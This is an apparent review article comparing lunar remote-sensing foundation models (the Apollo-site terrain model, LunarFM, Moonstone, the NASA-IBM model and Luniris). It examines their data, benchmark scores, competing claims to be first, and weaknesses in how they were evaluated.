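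Sander and colleagues used narrow-angle images of six Apollo landing sites, with pixels of about half a metre. They reserved Apollo 11 for testing and cut the other five into about 1.7 million tiles, but neighbouring tiles overlap by six-sevenths, so the training data are less varied than 1.7 million separate tiles would be. They report that the network learned physically plausible relations between the four kinds of data. The heights it learned from were themselves calculated from the shading in the photographs, guided by a coarse terrain model. A close match would therefore show that the network can reproduce that calculation, but not that its heights are correct. The Sun was also 41 to 49 degrees above the horizon in all six images, so the results give little evidence of how the network would perform on polar terrain, where the Sun stays low.

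LunarFM, announced in Luxembourg in January 2026, covers a much larger area in less detail. In *LunarFM*, Girona-Mata, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) combined 18 data layers from six instruments on three missions. Each tile is half a degree across, or about 15 kilometres from north to south, with pixels of about 135 metres. During pretraining, they hid 85% of the patches and trained the network to reconstruct the measurements rather than codes.

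The encoder then summarises each tile in 768 numbers. A tile contains 18 × 112 × 112 = 225,792 values, so the summary is about 300 times smaller. Scientists can download the summaries and train a small program on them on an ordinary computer, instead of fine-tuning the encoder.

In one test, Girona-Mata and colleagues trained such a program to map titanium from only ten tiles. The correlation with the reference map was 0.78 when they chose the tiles using an expert's map of titanium-rich areas. With ten random tiles, it averaged 0.65 and varied about ten times as much from run to run. They didn't compare the summaries with the raw data, so the result doesn't show how much pretraining helped.

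In their geology test, accuracy depended greatly on which part of the Moon they used for testing. The task was to identify which of 49 types of geological unit covered most of a tile. Accuracy was 33.6% when training and test areas alternated in diagonal bands across the Moon. It fell to 19.8% when they reserved the easternmost fifth of the map for testing, and to 14.6% with the northernmost fifth. Training the NASA-IBM model on ice scores from one pole and testing it on the other could cause a similar drop.

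The strongest evidence for lunar pretraining comes from *Moonstone* (Prasad and Mazumder, 2026), which presents a model and a set of six tests. The model uses 28 data layers from five missions, with pixels of about 237 metres. It groups the layers by physical type, such as temperature or gravity, and is designed to ignore instruments that have no data for a place, which matters because the radar data cover less than a fifth of the Moon. Pretraining took about 40 GPU-hours.

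On the same 49 types of geological unit, Moonstone reached 56% accuracy after full fine-tuning, compared with 40% when training started from random weights. The best of three models pretrained on images of the Earth reached 42%. A network pretrained on photographs reached 33%, but its encoder was frozen, so it should be compared with the 52% that Moonstone reached with a frozen encoder. Prasad and Mazumder also removed parts of the design one at a time, which the developers of the NASA-IBM model have not yet done. Removing the rule for ignoring missing instruments lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points.

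One weakness is that Moonstone's pretraining used tiles from the whole Moon, including the test areas. Luniris, which builds on Moonstone, avoids this in its own version of the Moonstone tests by leaving some regions out of pretraining. It uses 30 layers of data, including fuller radar data, and records where measurements are missing.

| Model | Date | Area covered | Pixel size in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
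| Apollo-site terrain model | May 2025 | six landing sites | about 0.5 m |
| LunarFM | January 2026 (full paper in July) | 70° south to 70° north | about 135 m |
| Moonstone | July 2026 | whole Moon, with gaps | about 237 m |
| NASA-IBM model | September 2026 | most of the Moon, with small areas in close-up | about 100 m and 1 m |
| Luniris | November 2026 | whole Moon, with gaps | about 237 m |

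### Which was first?

IBM Research claims that no earlier AI model had combined several kinds of lunar data taken from different angles and at different scales. LunarFM had combined data from six instruments eight months earlier, so the NASA-IBM model wasn't the first to use several kinds of data. The full claim is easier to defend, because none of the earlier models in the table combined both camera scales with lighting angles. LunarFM used maps at one scale, and the Apollo-site model used only close-ups and had no information about the Sun's position.

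LunarFM's claim to be first also depends on what counts as a foundation model. Trillium Technologies' press release *Talking to the Moon* (14 January 2026) calls it the world's first multimodal foundation model for lunar exploration and resources. Sander and colleagues had already used the term "foundation model" in May 2025 for a network with four kinds of lunar data. But their network reconstructed terrain at a few sites, while LunarFM covers most of the Moon and serves several purposes.

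Prasad and Mazumder make the narrower claim that theirs is the first "multi-modal foundation model benchmark" for lunar remote sensing. Their tests came out about two months before SomBench.

According to The Next Web, the NASA-IBM model's creators describe their data as the first unified, machine-learning-ready dataset of the Moon, but the LunarFM and Moonstone teams had already published papers on aligned lunar datasets prepared for machine learning. Fraccaro and colleagues claim only that their dataset is the largest they know of, which is more plausible. They discuss LunarFM and the Apollo-site model as earlier work but don't mention Moonstone.

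### A comparison on the same tasks

Ren and colleagues tested three lunar models and six Earth models on the SomBench and Moonstone tasks. These are their results with full fine-tuning:

| Task and measure | NASA-IBM | Luniris | Moonstone | Best Earth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SomBench** | | | | |
| Craters, 100 m per pixel (mAP) | 0.255 | 0.237 | 0.163 | 0.166 |
| Craters, 1 m per pixel (mAP) | 0.164 | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.101 |
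| Lava patches (IoU, averaged over patch and background) | 0.749 | 0.638 | 0.702 | 0.740 |
| Ice scores (RMSE, lower is better) | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| **Moonstone tasks** | | | | |
| Geological units (accuracy) | 0.342 | 0.373 | 0.356 | 0.336 |
| Age of the surface (accuracy) | 0.484 | 0.532 | 0.505 | 0.515 |
| Iron and titanium (R²) | 0.910 | 0.911 | 0.884 | 0.899 |
| Temperature (R²) | 0.877 | 0.941 | 0.931 | 0.923 |
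| Outlines of maria (IoU) | 0.923 | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.924 |
| Craters over 10 km wide (IoU) | 0.666 | 0.693 | 0.631 | 0.617 |

The NASA-IBM model does best on the tests its own developers designed, and Luniris leads on most of the Moonstone tasks. Much of this is probably because each model does better on data similar to what it was pretrained on. Luniris was pretrained on nearly the same layers that the Moonstone tasks use, whereas the NASA-IBM model needed new input stages for 23 of the 30.

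The tie on metre-scale craters is more surprising, because Luniris's pretraining included no narrow-angle images. SwinV2-B did equally well in the developers' own test, and the two results together suggest that pretraining on such images adds little for this task.

The Earth models' scores are hard to trust. None exceeds an mAP of 0.175 on wide-angle craters with either fine-tuning method, although the random-start control scored 0.229 in the developers' tests. Pretrained networks would not normally do so much worse than one without pretraining, so something in the set-up may have lowered their scores. One of the Earth models, TerraMind, has the same design as the NASA-IBM model, so a well-matched test of it would help show how much difference it makes to pretrain on lunar data rather than Earth data.

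Moonstone's 36% on geological units is also far below the 56% in its original paper. Ren and colleagues used different test regions and had to recreate parts of the method that were missing from the released code, so either change could have lowered the score.

Their comparison also gives only one score for each model, without the spread between runs, and leaves out SwinV2-B and the other networks pretrained on photographs. It omits LunarFM because the team could not find its code or weights, although Girona-Mata and colleagues write that all their code and data are on the project's website.

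A stronger comparison would use areas that none of the models were trained on. The NASA-IBM developers reserved about 10% of their tiles for testing, and the LunarFM team about 23%. If those areas overlap only by chance, about 2% of the Moon would be new to both models, enough for roughly 300 wide-angle tiles. Moonstone would have to be pretrained again without that 2%.

The tasks would also have to suit each model. Kilometre-wide craters away from the poles would be a reasonable choice for models that work at a resolution of 100 metres or coarser, but the Apollo-site model would need a separate test of terrain heights. Ideally, a team that had built none of the models would run the tests, using several random seeds for each network and including a version of each design that starts from random weights.
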